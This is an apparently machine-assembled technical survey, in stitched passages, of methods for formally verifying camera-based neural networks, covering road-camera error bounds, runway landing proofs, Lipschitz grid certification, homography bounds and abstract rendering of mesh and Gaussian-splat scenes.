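The proof requires four conditions. The cells must cover all of S, the first interval must contain every true value in the cell, the box must contain every image from the cell, and the second interval must contain every output on the box. A set that is larger than necessary only loosens the bound, but the proof fails if any set is too small. On a rectangular grid, the first two conditions are trivial. The third depends on modeling the camera's geometry correctly, and the fourth depends on the solver.

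### A camera above a painted road

The scene is a flat, straight road with a centreline and two side lines, under a black sky. One unit of length is roughly 5 centimetres, so the camera is about a metre above the road and the side lines are about 2.5 metres from the centreline. Only the camera's position and angle vary. Its offset δ from the centreline ranges from −40 to 40 units, and its viewing angle θ from −60° to 60°.

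An image has 32 × 32 grey pixels. For each one, the simulator sends a ray through the pixel's centre and takes the brightness of the point where the ray meets the scene. The rays of the upper 16 rows all meet the sky. In the lower half, multiplying out the camera matrices in the paper's appendix gives the sideways position of the point on the road:

X = δ + k(a cos θ − sin θ)

Here a is the pixel's horizontal position in the image, and k is how far ahead of the camera the ray reaches the ground. Just below the horizon k is 250 units, and in the bottom row it is about 8. The road looks the same along its whole length, so a pixel's brightness depends only on X. Yang and Rinard therefore need only the smallest and largest X in a cell. These occur at the corners of the cell or at an angle where the ray points straight across the road, so checking a few points gives the pixel's exact range.

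Even a small cell can give some pixels a wide range of values. Across a cell of 0.1 units by 0.1°, with the camera looking straight down the road, the ground point shown by a central pixel just below the horizon moves sideways by about 0.54 units. Brightness changes from 0.3 to 1.0 over 2 units at the edge of a side line, so that pixel can change by about 0.19, nearly a fifth of the full scale. In the bottom row, the point moves by only about 0.11 units and the brightness changes by 0.04.

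A box also lets each pixel vary independently, so it includes arrays in which one pixel shows the painted edge shifted left and its neighbour shows it shifted right. No camera position can produce such an array. This is the same kind of slack as the bright road and nearly black coat in the one-neuron example. Computing boxes for a scene with curved or overlapping objects requires a more complex camera model.

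The network has two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 filters, a layer of 100 neurons, and two outputs, one for the offset and one for the angle. If the convolutions pad the image borders in the usual way, it has about 6,200 ReLUs. Yang and Rinard trained it on 130,000 simulated images from a slightly wider range of offsets and angles than S covers (±50 units and ±70°).

For step 4 they solved mixed-integer programs, which give the exact output range over a box. Solving time depends on how many ReLUs could be either on or off within the box, and smaller cells leave fewer of them uncertain. Yang and Rinard explain in their lecture that the solver first uses interval arithmetic to settle as many neurons as it can, then applies a slower, tighter method to the rest.

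### What they proved about the road

Dividing S into cells of 0.1 units by 0.1° gives 800 × 1,200 = 960,000 cells. Each cell needs four optimisations, to find the highest and lowest values of the two outputs. The run took about 15 hours on 40 processors, or a little over half a second of processor time per optimisation.

| | Offset (units) | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the range | 80 | 120° |
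| Proved maximum error | 12.66 | 7.13° |
| Largest error found by sampling | 9.12 | 4.08° |
| Proved error bound on 99% of S | 2.65 | 3.69° |
| Gap between proof and sampling on 99% of S | 1.41 | 1.9° |

An offset error of 12.66 units is about 63 centimetres, too much for steering a car in a lane 2.5 metres wide. Overestimation by the verifier explains only part of this figure, because sampling found a real error of 9.12 units, or 46 centimetres. The paper's heatmaps show that the network really does make large errors in most areas where the proved bound is large. The proved offset error is below 2.65 units, or 13 centimetres, across 99% of S. But that is 99% of the rectangle's area, and a car could spend much more than 1% of its time in the remaining 9,600 or so cells.

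Yang and Rinard give two reasons why the proved bounds exceed the sampled errors. The first is that step 5 compares intervals. On the cell from 10.0 to 10.1, a perfect network would give outputs from 10.0 to 10.1, but Tiler would report an error bound of 0.1 instead of zero. The second is that the boxes include impossible images, which widen the output range.

The first reason explains little of the gap. Suppose the boxes contained only real images and the network's true error in a cell were at most E. Then u′ᵢ ≤ uᵢ + E and l′ᵢ ≥ lᵢ − E, so eᵢ ≤ E + (uᵢ − lᵢ). The comparison therefore adds at most the width of a cell, 0.1 units or 0.1°. The proved and sampled maxima differ by 3.54 units and 3.05°, so nearly all of the gap must come from the impossible images or from errors that the sampling missed. Yang and Rinard sampled each cell at a spacing of 0.05, which can miss a narrow peak. The results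 therefore establish only that the largest offset error lies between 9.12 and 12.66.

Rounding errors in the solver's arithmetic are another weak point. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked image classifiers that had been verified as robust around certain images using MIPVerify, the solver whose method Tiler uses. They found altered images within the permitted range that the running network misclassified purely because of rounding. The attack required tuning the brightness of the original image to within about a ten-millionth of the point where the solver's verdict changes. Rounding on this scale matters less for an error bound than for a label, because it would change 12.66 only in its later decimals. Proofs about the actual running program, including its rounding, are still at an early stage. The benchmark in *Floating-Point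 Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) goes up to networks with 170,000 parameters, slightly fewer than the road network's 214,000 or so.

### Choosing the size of the cells

Smaller cells reduce both kinds of slack. Yang and Rinard tried five sizes from 0.05 to 0.8, and the bounds became tighter at each reduction. Total time was lowest at around 0.2. Smaller cells take longer because there are more of them, and larger cells take longer because so many ReLUs become uncertain that each optimisation slows down sharply. Cells smaller than 0.2 still prove more, despite the extra time. With tolerances of 2.65 units and 3.69°, they verified 85.2% of S using cells of 0.2, but only 13.5% using cells of 0.4.

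A later version of the paper (2022) adds adaptive splitting. The algorithm starts with cells of 0.2 and gives each optimisation five seconds. If a cell exceeds a tolerance or runs out of time, the algorithm cuts it into four and tries again, down to a smallest size of 0.05. This verified 99.7% of S in 9.05 hours, while a uniform grid of 0.05 cells needed 45.5 hours for the same share. Adaptive splitting was faster because more than 80% of S never needed splitting. Loose bounds can't explain all of the remaining 0.3%, since an offset error of 9.12 exceeds the tolerance however small the cells are.

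### The cost of more parameters

Two parameters are very few for a road scene. If an engineer added camera height and daylight brightness, with 1,000 steps each, the number of cells would grow by a factor of a million, to 960 billion. At the same speed, the computation would take 15 million hours, or about 1,700 years, instead of 15 hours.

That figure holds only if each cell takes no longer to check than before, which is probably optimistic. A change in daylight alters every pixel of the road, so the boxes would widen and more ReLUs would become uncertain. The figure also holds only if 1,000 steps per parameter are necessary. With 100 steps the run would take 17 years, and with 10 about two months, but the bounds would be looser. Because the cells are independent, the time falls in proportion to the number of processors, and 40,000 processors would need a little under two years.

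If adaptive splitting saved the same factor of five, it would cut 1,700 years to about 340. It could save much more if one of the new parameters hardly affects the network and the algorithm leaves that parameter unsplit. Yang and Rinard's version halves every parameter's range at once, which turns one cell into 4 with two parameters, 16 with four and 1,024 with ten. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), current verifiers usually halve the range of one chosen parameter at a time.

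In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied controllers that act on camera images and split each loose cell along the parameter that most changes the controller's actions. On a task with four parameters, balancing a pole on a moving cart, this left 8.18% of the starting configurations undecided, whereas halving every parameter left 21.88% undecided in the same computing time.

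Verifiers have also become much faster since 2019. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) runs the splitting on graphics processors. When its bounds prove a property on only part of a cell, it splits the cell and then cuts the proved part away from each half. On one benchmark this reduced subproblems from 142 million to 5.3 million, but the time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds because each subproblem took more work. On a stability proof for a drone controller, it settled 1.1 billion subproblems in about 22 hours, or about 14,000 per second. At that rate the 960 billion road cells would take just over two years.

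This comparison makes the road problem look easier than it is, because the drone controller takes the vehicle's state directly and processes no image. However fast the verifier is, adding a third and fourth parameter with 1,000 steps each would multiply the time by a million. This helps explain why the braking proofs in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) still use a grid over two quantities, distance and speed, with 100 steps each.

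### A noisy sensor

The 2022 version also applies Tiler to a classifier. A LiDAR sensor, which measures distances with laser beams, faces a road sign that is square, triangular or circular. The sensor's distance from the sign ranges from 30 to 60 units and its angle from −45° to 45°. The network classifies the sign's shape from 32 × 32 measured distances. Every configuration in a cell has the same shape, so a cell counts as verified if the solver shows that the correct shape's score is at least as high as the other two throughout the box.

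The measurements carry Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, so no finite box can contain every possible reading. Yang and Rinard widen each beam's range by five standard deviations on both sides. All 1,024 readings then fall inside the box with probability above 0.999, so the guarantee is probabilistic. The chance that a scan has a reading outside the box is at most about 6 in 10,000, which at ten scans a second could mean one such scan every three minutes or so. A reading outside the box doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong answer.

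They also tested a binarised network, whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1 and whose neurons output only 0 or 1. A solver for purely logical formulas can handle such a network.

| Network | Cells per shape | Time (s) | Share of S verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5,400 | 17,124 | 96.9% |
| Ordinary | 21,600 | 35,599 | 98.6% |
| Ordinary | adaptive | 7,563 | 98.6% |
| Binarised | 5,400 | 34.9 | 96.3% |
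| Binarised | 21,600 | 180.9 | 98.3% |
| Binarised | adaptive | 34.8 | 98.3% |

The binarised network loses less than one percentage point of verified area and is 200 to 500 times faster to check. An engineer who is free to choose the network can save far more time by using a binarised one than by using adaptive splitting.

Yang and Rinard proved that the ordinary network always recognises the triangle. They then looked at some of the inputs that had made the proof fail in other cells. Some resembled the sign they were supposed to show, which suggests a real weakness in the network. Others didn't, and were included only because the box was too large. Tiler can't distinguish the two kinds. Its solver is complete for a box, but an array in the box is a counterexample only if some configuration produces it, and the solver doesn't check that.

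### Does a new image belong to the verified set?

A running system receives an image without its configuration. The error bound holds if the image is feasible, so the system would need a way to check this. In the first version of the paper, Yang and Rinard knew of no tractable method, but they pointed out that it is easy to check whether the image lies in one of the boxes. The later version turns this into a run-time check that flags any image outside every box.

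Every feasible image passes the check because the boxes cover them all, but an infeasible image can also lie in a box and pass. The solver bounded the network's output over the entire box, so the output on such an image is still within eᵢ of every true value in the cell. Whether that output is right depends on what the image shows, and the specification defines no true value for an infeasible image. In their slides for *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, Yang and Rinard argue that if the box is small, the truth for such an image is probably close to that of the feasible images around it. They acknowledge that this is an assumption, the same one that underlies work on local robustness.

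Searching all 960,000 boxes took 1.04 seconds per image, too slow for a moving car. The network's output can narrow the search. If an image lies in a box, every true value in that box's cell is within the global bound of the output, so searching only the cells within 12.66 units and 7.13° of the output always gives the same result as a full search. Away from the edges of S, these make up 3.8% of all cells, which should make the search about 27 times faster. Yang and Rinard measured a 26-fold speedup, to 0.04 seconds per image.

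The check correctly classified all 1,500 test images, of which 500 were feasible, 500 had random noise added to every pixel, and 500 came from a different scene with a wider road and a double centreline. The noisy images were an easy test because the upper half of every feasible image is completely black, so any noise in those 512 pixels shows that an image is not feasible. The other scene was harder because its sky is presumably just as black, leaving only the road to distinguish it.

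Like the proof, the check needs more resources as the number of boxes grows. With one byte for each limit, the boxes for the road take up about 2 gigabytes, and a million times as many would take up 2 petabytes, far more than a car could carry. The sky alone would also make the check reject practically every photograph of a real road. To let a cloudy sky through, someone would have to widen the ranges of all 512 sky pixels and then recompute the bounds on the network's output for the larger boxes.

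## Proofs that include the camera's geometry or a whole renderer

Tiler keeps the camera outside the solver, which receives only a box of images for each cell. The alternative is to write the simulator as layers of a network and verify p(g(s)) as a single function. A runway is a good test case because its outline is known in advance and it lies on flat ground.

### A camera made of ReLUs

*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) includes the camera's geometry in its proofs about an aircraft that lands using a camera. The scene contains only a runway, represented by two parallel lines 3,000 metres long and 40 metres apart. A configuration gives the aircraft's distance from the runway, its height and its pitch. The image has 16 × 16 pixels, each white if a runway line passes through it and black otherwise. The network's output is a command for how fast to change the pitch, rather than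 an estimate of the configuration.

The main obstacle is perspective. In a pinhole camera, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears at the horizontal position

u = u₀ + fX/Z

where u₀ is the centre of the image and f is the focal length in pixels. A ReLU network can only compute piecewise linear functions, so it can't divide by Z exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry avoid the division by changing coordinates. Instead of metres, they describe the aircraft's position by the points where the ends of a runway line appear in the image, (ζ₁, ζ₂) for the near end and (ζ₃, ζ₄) for the far end. The division is then part of the conversion from metres, which takes place outside the network.

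The network still has to draw the line between those two points. Take one side of one pixel, from corner A to corner B. The runway line crosses it if the line's two ends lie on opposite sides of AB, and A and B lie on opposite sides of the runway line. The sign of a simple expression shows on which side a point lies. For the near end it is

O₁ = ζ₁(A_y − B_y) + ζ₂(B_x − A_x) + A_xB_y − A_yB_x

The corners are fixed numbers, so this is linear in ζ. The expressions for A and B also contain ζ₁ζ₄ − ζ₂ζ₃, which isn't linear, so the network receives that quantity as a fifth input. Comparing two signs requires only absolute values, because a and b have the same sign exactly when |a + b| = |a| + |b|. Absolute values can be computed with ReLUs, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

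Testing all four sides of a pixel takes 68 ReLUs per line, or 34,816 for two lines and 256 pixels. The controller has 256 ReLUs, so the camera has more than 130 times as many as the network it feeds.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry state that their network produces exactly the same images as the camera, but this can't be true everywhere, because a ReLU network's output varies continuously and a black-and-white pixel jumps from 0 to 1. Near each jump, the network's images differ from the camera's, so the proof applies to a slightly different camera.

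Cells of equal size in the new coordinates also cover very different distances in the air. Suppose the near end of a runway line appears 1 pixel from the image centre when the aircraft is 1,000 metres away. It appears 2 pixels from the centre at 500 metres, 7 pixels at 143 metres and 8 pixels at 125 metres. The cell between 1 and 2 pixels therefore covers 500 metres of the approach, while the cell between 7 and 8 pixels covers only 18 metres.

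### What the landing proof covers

The property concerns the closed loop: the aircraft must never enter an unsafe region around a distance of 800 metres, a height of 200 metres and a pitch of 1 radian. Santa Cruz and Shoukry divide the range of ζ₁, ζ₂ and ζ₃ into 16³ = 4,096 cells. From the equations of flight, they work out how far the command anywhere in a cell may differ from the command at its centre before the aircraft could reach the unsafe region. The answer is 1.1 radians per second. A verifier called PeregriNN then checks for each cell, with centre c, that

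|p(g(s)) − p(g(c))| ≤ 1.1 for every s in the cell

This is a local robustness question about aircraft positions instead of pixel values. Santa Cruz and Shoukry report that the network is safe and that a cell took 76 seconds on average. They give timings for 100 random cells and for cells 1 to 500. At that average, all 4,096 cells would take about 87 hours. Analyzing the flight equations took another 2,000 to 7,000 seconds for each of the seven limits they tried.

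The result is weaker than "safe landing" suggests. A limit of 1.1 radians per second lets the pitch command vary by 63° per second in either direction. The analysis covers 2 seconds of flight, in 20 steps of 0.1 seconds, which is 50 metres at 25 metres per second. The printed algorithm also overwrites its verdict at each cell, so a violation in the first cell would be lost if the last cell passed. Any real implementation has to preserve the violation.

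### Certifying a pose estimator on a grid

Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) returned to perception itself in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*. Their network receives a black-and-white image of a flat object and estimates the camera's pose (its position and three angles). The object is either a road sign or a 30-by-10-centimetre model of runway markings. As before, the simulator is a network whose weights are calculated from geometry. It represents the object as a set of polygons and makes a pixel white if the pixel lies on the same side of every edge of at least one polygon.

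At 640 × 480 pixels, the simulator for the runway markings has about 47 million ReLUs, far too many for the kind of solver used on the landing network. Santa Cruz and colleagues therefore use no solver at all. They run the pose estimator on every pose in a grid with steps of 50 mm and 5°, record the largest error E, and use Lipschitz constants to cover the poses in between. A Lipschitz constant is a limit on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. Let L_g be the constant for the simulator and L_p the one for the estimator. Any pose s has a grid pose s′ within some distance η. The two images differ by at most L_g η, so the two estimates differ by at most L_p L_g η. Adding the error at s′ and the distance between the poses gives

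‖p(g(s)) − s‖ ≤ E + η + L_p L_g η

The published theorem also includes a term δ, the largest distance between two poses that produce the same image. Santa Cruz and colleagues set it to zero because no two poses on the grid shared an image. Such pairs certainly exist between grid points, since a tiny movement can leave every pixel unchanged, but the argument above holds without δ.

The table below shows their results and the worst error of a baseline that ignores the image and always outputs the middle of the permitted range.

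| | Road sign | Runway model |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the object | 350–1,500 mm | 1,200–4,000 mm |
| Largest rotation about each axis | 45°, 20°, 16° | 20°, 15°, 20° |
| Poses on the grid | 1.58 million | 5.83 million |
| Median error on random grid poses | 57 mm, 1.7° | 128 mm, 2.5° |
| Largest error on the grid | 375 mm, 16.0° | 1,963 mm, 24.5° |
| Stated bound for all poses | 434 mm, 21.8° | 2,033 mm, 31.5° |
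| Worst error of a constant answer | 816 mm, 45° | 1,637 mm, 20° |

For the runway, always giving the same answer has a lower worst-case error than the trained network on both measures. The network is usually far more accurate, but a pilot who already knows the permitted range learns nothing more from its error bound.

The bounds also don't follow from the constants in the paper. Santa Cruz and colleagues use L_g = 1, but a simulator that draws black-and-white images has no finite Lipschitz constant, because an arbitrarily small movement can flip a pixel. Two different black-and-white images differ by at least 1, so with L_g = 1, any two poses less than one unit apart would give identical images. Every pose would then give the same image, by the same stepwise argument that rules out literal global robustness.

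The estimator's constant, 0.1651 for the sign, is also doubtful. Two images of 640 × 480 pixels differ by at most √307,200, or about 554, so the estimates for any two images would differ by at most 0.1651 × 554 ≈ 92 mm. An estimator whose output varied so little would be wrong by around half a metre at the nearest or farthest distance from the sign, yet the largest measured error is 375 mm. The constant is probably in different units from those the calculation assumes, in which case the true margin could be much larger than the 58 mm that Santa Cruz and colleagues add. Until someone corrects this, the result is a thorough test of the poses on a grid but not a proof about the poses between them.

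At the measured speeds, rendering the grid takes about an hour and a half for the sign and 50 hours for the runway. With six parameters, halving every grid step would multiply the rendering time by 64.

A proof here may not need a neural network. One classical method, which fits the sign's known outline to the image, had a median error of 3.7 mm. But it gave a usable answer for only 84% of the poses, and its orientation estimates were off by up to 66°, partly because the sign looks the same when rotated by 120°. The network doesn't have this problem because its permitted range excludes the other two orientations.

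### Moving the camera in front of a photograph

A flat scene can be handled without a simulator, because two views of the same plane are related by a homography, a formula that gives, for each pixel in the new view, the matching point in the old one. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to take one photograph and bound every image the camera would have taken from slightly different poses. Kouvaros and Lomuscio, who are among its authors, had previously transformed a given image with two-dimensional shifts and brightness changes, and the new method extends their idea to movements of the camera in space.

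Turning the camera sideways by an angle ψ is the simplest case. A pixel in column u views the scene at an angle α from the camera's axis, where tan α = (u − u₀)/f. After the turn it views the scene at α + ψ, so its new value comes from column

u₀ + f tan(α + ψ)

of the original photograph. As ψ grows, the pixel's value traces a curve, for example from black through white to grey as the edge of a traffic sign passes. The method encloses this curve between straight lines:

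1. Compute the pixel's value at a number of sample angles, and fit a line (or two joined lines) just below the samples.
2. Find a limit on how far the line rises above the true curve between samples. If it is too high by 0.00 at one sample and 0.02 at the next, the samples are 0.1° apart, and the difference changes by at most 0.4 per degree, then it is too high by at most 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03 between them.
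3. Where this limit is too loose, split the interval and repeat.
4. Lower the line by the final limit. It now lies below the curve everywhere.

Repeating this from above gives the upper bound. The method can use a Lipschitz constant because it interpolates between neighbouring pixels of the photograph, so the values change gradually. The bounds also remain functions of ψ. Durand and colleagues modified their verifier, VENUS, to accept them in that form, which preserves the constraint that all the pixels belong to the same turn of the camera.

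The table gives the share of images for which the method proved that the network's label can't change, out of 100 images from each of three standard test sets.

| Camera movement | Handwritten digits | Small photographs | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn sideways by up to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Tilt by up to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Move forward by up to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Average time to bound the pixels | 42 s | 31 min | 5 min |
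| Average time to verify the network | 8 s | 41 s | 89 min |

Across all six movements tested, 178 of the 600 questions about traffic signs timed out, so 0% doesn't mean that every label changes. For the digits, the share falls from 76% for a turn of up to 1° to 0% at 10°.

Durand and colleagues also tested a network that decides whether a runway is visible, which could help a pilot choose between landing and going around. They could certify only 16% of the test images against movements of 10 centimetres and 1% against rotations of 1°, although a landing aircraft moves and rotates more than this within a fraction of a second.

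All these guarantees are local, and they also depend on the scene. If the camera only rotates, the formula holds for any scene because the camera's centre doesn't move. If the camera changes position, the formula holds only for the flat part of the scene. Trees beside the runway, for example, would shift differently from the runway. Rotation also brings into view a strip that the photograph doesn't contain, which the standard tests fill with black. Filling it with a reflection of the picture at its border instead didn't change the traffic sign results.

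A photograph of a flat sign could in principle support a global proof, because a homography can turn it into the sign's image from any camera pose. The proof would have to divide the full range of poses into cells and bound each one, and the digit results suggest the cells could be at most a few degrees wide.

### Scenes made of triangles

Most scenes aren't flat, and nearer objects hide farther ones. Graphics programs usually represent such a scene as a mesh of coloured triangles. To draw it, a renderer projects each triangle onto the image, colours the pixels inside, and keeps the colour of the nearest triangle wherever several overlap.

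Habeeb, Deka and colleagues, in *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, began with regions of space in which the camera takes the same image. Their renderer moves each corner of a triangle to the pixel that contains it before colouring, so the image stays the same as long as every corner stays in its pixel. The network therefore receives the same image throughout a region, and a verifier has to run it only once per region. They used this to prove that a road-following drone reaches its target without a collision in scenes with around 100 triangles. The camera always faces the same way.

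The difficulty is the number of regions. One example camera in the paper has 1,920 × 1,080 pixels and views triangles 10 metres away. At that distance a pixel covers 3.7 by 4.9 millimetres, so a corner moves into a different pixel if the camera moves farther than that. Covering one square metre of camera positions would take more than 50,000 regions, and each additional corner in the scene divides them into smaller ones.

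In *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues therefore allow the image to vary. An interval image stores a minimum and a maximum value for each colour of each pixel, over all the camera positions in a region. For each triangle, the renderer computes the range of colours and depths it could give a pixel, then merges the ranges of all the triangles that might be nearest. A network verifier takes the interval image as its input. If the result is inconclusive, the algorithm splits the region and tries again, much like Tiler's adaptive version. The method covers changes in the camera's position but not rotations.

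### Rendering a Gaussian splat scene from many poses at once

A computer can learn a Gaussian splat scene from ordinary photographs, whereas a designer has to build a triangle mesh. The splat scene consists of many soft, partly transparent blobs, each a three-dimensional Gaussian with a centre, a covariance matrix that gives its size and shape, a colour, and an opacity between 0 and 1. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) presents AbstractSplat, which computes lower and upper bounds on every pixel in an image of such a scene over a continuous range of camera positions and angles.

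The ordinary renderer works in four steps, and AbstractSplat replaces each by a version that accepts ranges.

The first step expresses every Gaussian in the camera's coordinates, and the second projects it onto the image. Bound propagation works well for the additions and multiplications in these steps. Projection normally involves dividing by depth, but multiplying the formulas through by depth removes this division.

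The third step finds how opaque each Gaussian is at a given pixel. If v is the offset from the Gaussian's centre to the pixel, Σ its projected 2 × 2 covariance matrix and o its opacity, the effective opacity is

a = o · exp(−½ vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

The inverse Σ⁻¹ causes trouble. The textbook formula divides by the determinant, and the same uncertain entries appear above and below the fraction line. Bound propagation treats them as partly independent, so the bounds become too wide. AbstractSplat instead picks a reference matrix Σ₀ in the middle of the range, sets R = I − ΣΣ₀⁻¹, and uses the series

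Σ⁻¹ = Σ₀⁻¹(I + R + R² + … + Rᵏ) + remainder

The sum contains no division. If the norm r of R is below 1, the remainder is at most ‖Σ₀⁻¹‖ rᵏ⁺¹/(1 − r). In one dimension, if the variance is between 1.6 and 2.4 and the reference is 2, r is at most 0.2, and with the default k = 8 the remainder is below 0.0000004. If r isn't below 1, the algorithm splits the range. On one matrix in the paper, the bounds were 1.22 apart with the textbook formula and 0.70 apart with the series, while random sampling found a true spread of 0.66.

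Long, thin Gaussians remain a problem because their matrices are nearly singular. In another example, every entry of Σ was known to within about 1%, but the computed bounds on the first entry of its inverse ran from 38 to 52. Li and colleagues retrained the scene with a penalty on thin Gaussians, which made the bounds much tighter. Like the coding rules that CAMUS cites, the penalty makes verification easier by restricting how the thing being verified can be built.

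The fourth step blends the colours from front to back. The ordinary renderer sorts the Gaussians by depth and lets each one cover part of what lies behind it. AbstractSplat avoids sorting by comparing every pair. If Gaussian i has colour cᵢ and depth dᵢ, the pixel's colour is

Σᵢ aᵢcᵢ · Πⱼ (1 − aⱼ·[dⱼ < dᵢ])

where the bracket is 1 if j is in front of i and 0 otherwise. For a single known pose this gives exactly the same colour as sorting.

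### When the order of two Gaussians is uncertain

The difference appears when the camera's range includes poses in which either Gaussian could be in front. Suppose a grey-scale pixel shows only two. Gaussian A has effective opacity 0.8 and brightness 1, and B has opacity 0.5 and brightness 0.6. There are two possible results:

- With A in front, the pixel is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.86.
- With B in front, it is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.70.

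Interval arithmetic on the pairwise formula bounds each Gaussian's contribution separately. A adds 0.8 if it is in front of B and 0.4 if it is behind. B adds 0.3 if it is in front of A and 0.06 if it is behind. The sum therefore lies between 0.46, which requires each Gaussian to be behind the other, and 1.10, which requires each to be in front of the other.

Sorting gives an even wider range. Either Gaussian could be first or second, so the bounds allow A to occupy both places. The front place contributes at most 0.8, and the back place at most 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, where 0.5 is the fraction of light B would let through if it were in front. The interval becomes 0.36 to 1.20. In a test with three Gaussians, Li and colleagues found an upper bound for one red pixel of 0.653 with sorting and 0.575 with pairwise comparison. The highest value they found by sampling was 0.574.

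Smaller cells reduce the number of uncertain pairs but can't remove them all. Wherever two depths cross, some cell contains the crossing, and the interval for that pair stays as wide as before. A scene with hundreds of thousands of Gaussians has many such crossings.

### How tight the pixel bounds are

The paper measures tightness by the gap between the upper and lower bounds, combined over the three colour channels. A gap of √3, about 1.73, means nothing is known about the pixel. The table shows some of the results next to the spread found by sampling random poses.

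| Scene | Gaussians | Camera range | Cells | Image | Time | Mean gap, proved | Mean gap, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pine trees | 113,368 | ±2 along one axis | 10 | 72 × 72 | 4 min | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Pine trees | 113,368 | ±10 along one axis | 200 | 72 × 72 | 82 min | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Lego bulldozer | 56,989 | ±0.1 along three axes | 20 | 80 × 80 | 45 min | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Lego bulldozer | 56,989 | ±0.2 along three axes | 40 | 80 × 80 | 74 min | 1.01 | 0.67 |
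| Airport | 878,217 | ±0.5 along three axes | 1 | 160 × 160 | 20 min | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Tree stump | 751,333 | ±0.002 along three axes | 1 | 200 × 200 | 10 min | 0.12 | 0.01 |

The scale is impressive for a method that encloses every possible image, but in most runs the bounds are several times wider than the spread found by sampling. For the bulldozer with a range of ±0.1, the bounds on a pixel cover about half of the possible brightness values on average. In ten of the thirteen runs, at least one pixel has no useful bound.

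The bounds also widen quickly. On one view of the pine trees, doubling the range from ±0.01 to ±0.02 raised the mean gap from 0.07 to 0.24, while the mean gap in the mesh method's interval images stayed at 0.05. According to the abstract, AbstractSplat is 2 to 14 times faster than the mesh method "while preserving precision". In the individual timings, the speed-up ranges from 1.3 to about 17 times. The mesh method's average bounds were equally tight or tighter in all eight comparisons, but AbstractSplat's bounds were tighter at the worst pixel in seven. AbstractSplat also covers rotations, which the mesh method can't.

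Li and colleagues analyse only the image and do not verify a network, leaving closed-loop verification for future work. The road experiment gives a rough idea of how small the pixel variation would need to be for a network proof. Within its cells, road pixels varied by roughly 0.04 to 0.19 and the sky did not vary. The tree stump's average variation is close to this, at about 0.07 per colour channel, but only for a range of ±0.002. The other runs in the table vary much more.

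Running time is the other limit. On a scene with 144,336 Gaussians, AbstractSplat took 105 seconds to bound an image of 49 × 49 pixels over a range of ±0.01. The road experiment had 960,000 cells. At that rate, computing the boxes for that many cells would take more than three years, not including the solver's time to verify the network.

### Images that no camera could take

Even with perfect bounds on each pixel, an interval image has the same weakness as Tiler's boxes, because it includes combinations of values that no camera position produces. For example, suppose a row of ten pixels shows the edge of a white wall, with black to the left of the edge and white to the right. As the camera moves, the edge can be in 11 places, so there are 11 possible images. Every pixel is black in some of them and white in others, so its interval is [0, 1], and the interval image contains all 2¹⁰ = 1,024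 black-and-white patterns, including stripes.

This matters because networks respond to patterns. For example, a neuron that detects fine stripes might add the ten pixels with alternating weights +1 and −1. Its sum is always 0 or −1 on the 11 real images, but ranges from −5 to 5 on the box. A verifier that works on the box must therefore allow for a strong response to stripes that never appear in the real images.

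Splitting the camera's range into ten cells solves the problem for a single row. Within each cell, the edge crosses only one pixel, so only that pixel is uncertain. But in a full image with 32 rows, a vertical edge crosses 32 pixels at once. These pixels are either all black or all white, but their intervals allow 2³² combinations of black and white. Using smaller cells works only if the pixels change gradually, as in the road scene with its softened edges, because the intervals then shrink with the cell. If the pixels change abruptly, the cell that contains the change has 32 uncertain pixels however small it is.

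Keeping the pixels tied to the camera's position avoids most of this. In NNLander-VeriF, the solver receives the camera's layers as well as the controller's, and the linear bounds of Durand and colleagues are all expressed in terms of the same angle. AbstractSplat also computes linear relations between the camera's pose and each pixel, but then reduces them to a lower and an upper image. Since it uses CROWN, a bound propagation tool made for neural networks, a natural next step would be to pass those relations directly to the network under test, though they would still be loose wherever the order of the Gaussians is uncertain. Replacing the renderer with a learned image generator, which is already a network, removes the need to bound depth sorting, but the proof then covers the generator's images instead of the renderer's.

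## Replacing the simulator with a learned image generator: lane distance and runway taxiing

A surrogate, written ĝ here, is a neural network that imitates the simulator g. Verifiers can handle it with the rules they already have for network layers. A developer renders several thousand configurations, trains ĝ to reproduce the images, and connects its output to the input of the perception network p. The property to verify is then

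∀ s ∈ S: |p(ĝ(s)) − d| ≤ ε

With two parameters and a 16 × 16 pixel image, the verifier searches two dimensions instead of 256. The property also no longer covers the striped patterns that make interval images a loose approximation, because ĝ generates each image as a whole. However, errors in ĝ's images affect the proof. If ĝ places a lane line 10 centimetres too far to the left, the verifier checks p on that image but still treats the original d as the true value.

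Two studies, from 2020 and 2021, established this method using networks that are small by current standards. In 2026, *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* reached a verdict on every cell of a larger braking system.

### A surrogate for lane images

In *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) verified a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane line. A configuration consists of the distance d, negative when the car is left of the line, and the yaw angle θ between the car's heading and the line. They collected 10,000 images in the driving simulator AirSim and reduced each to a black-and-white crop of 16 × 16 pixels.

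The surrogate passes d and θ through two layers of 64 ReLUs, then expands each of the last 64 values into a block of 2 × 2 pixels. The perception network, which was trained separately on the same images, first averages each 2 × 2 block, so its input is effectively 64 numbers. Each network has a little over 4,000 weights.

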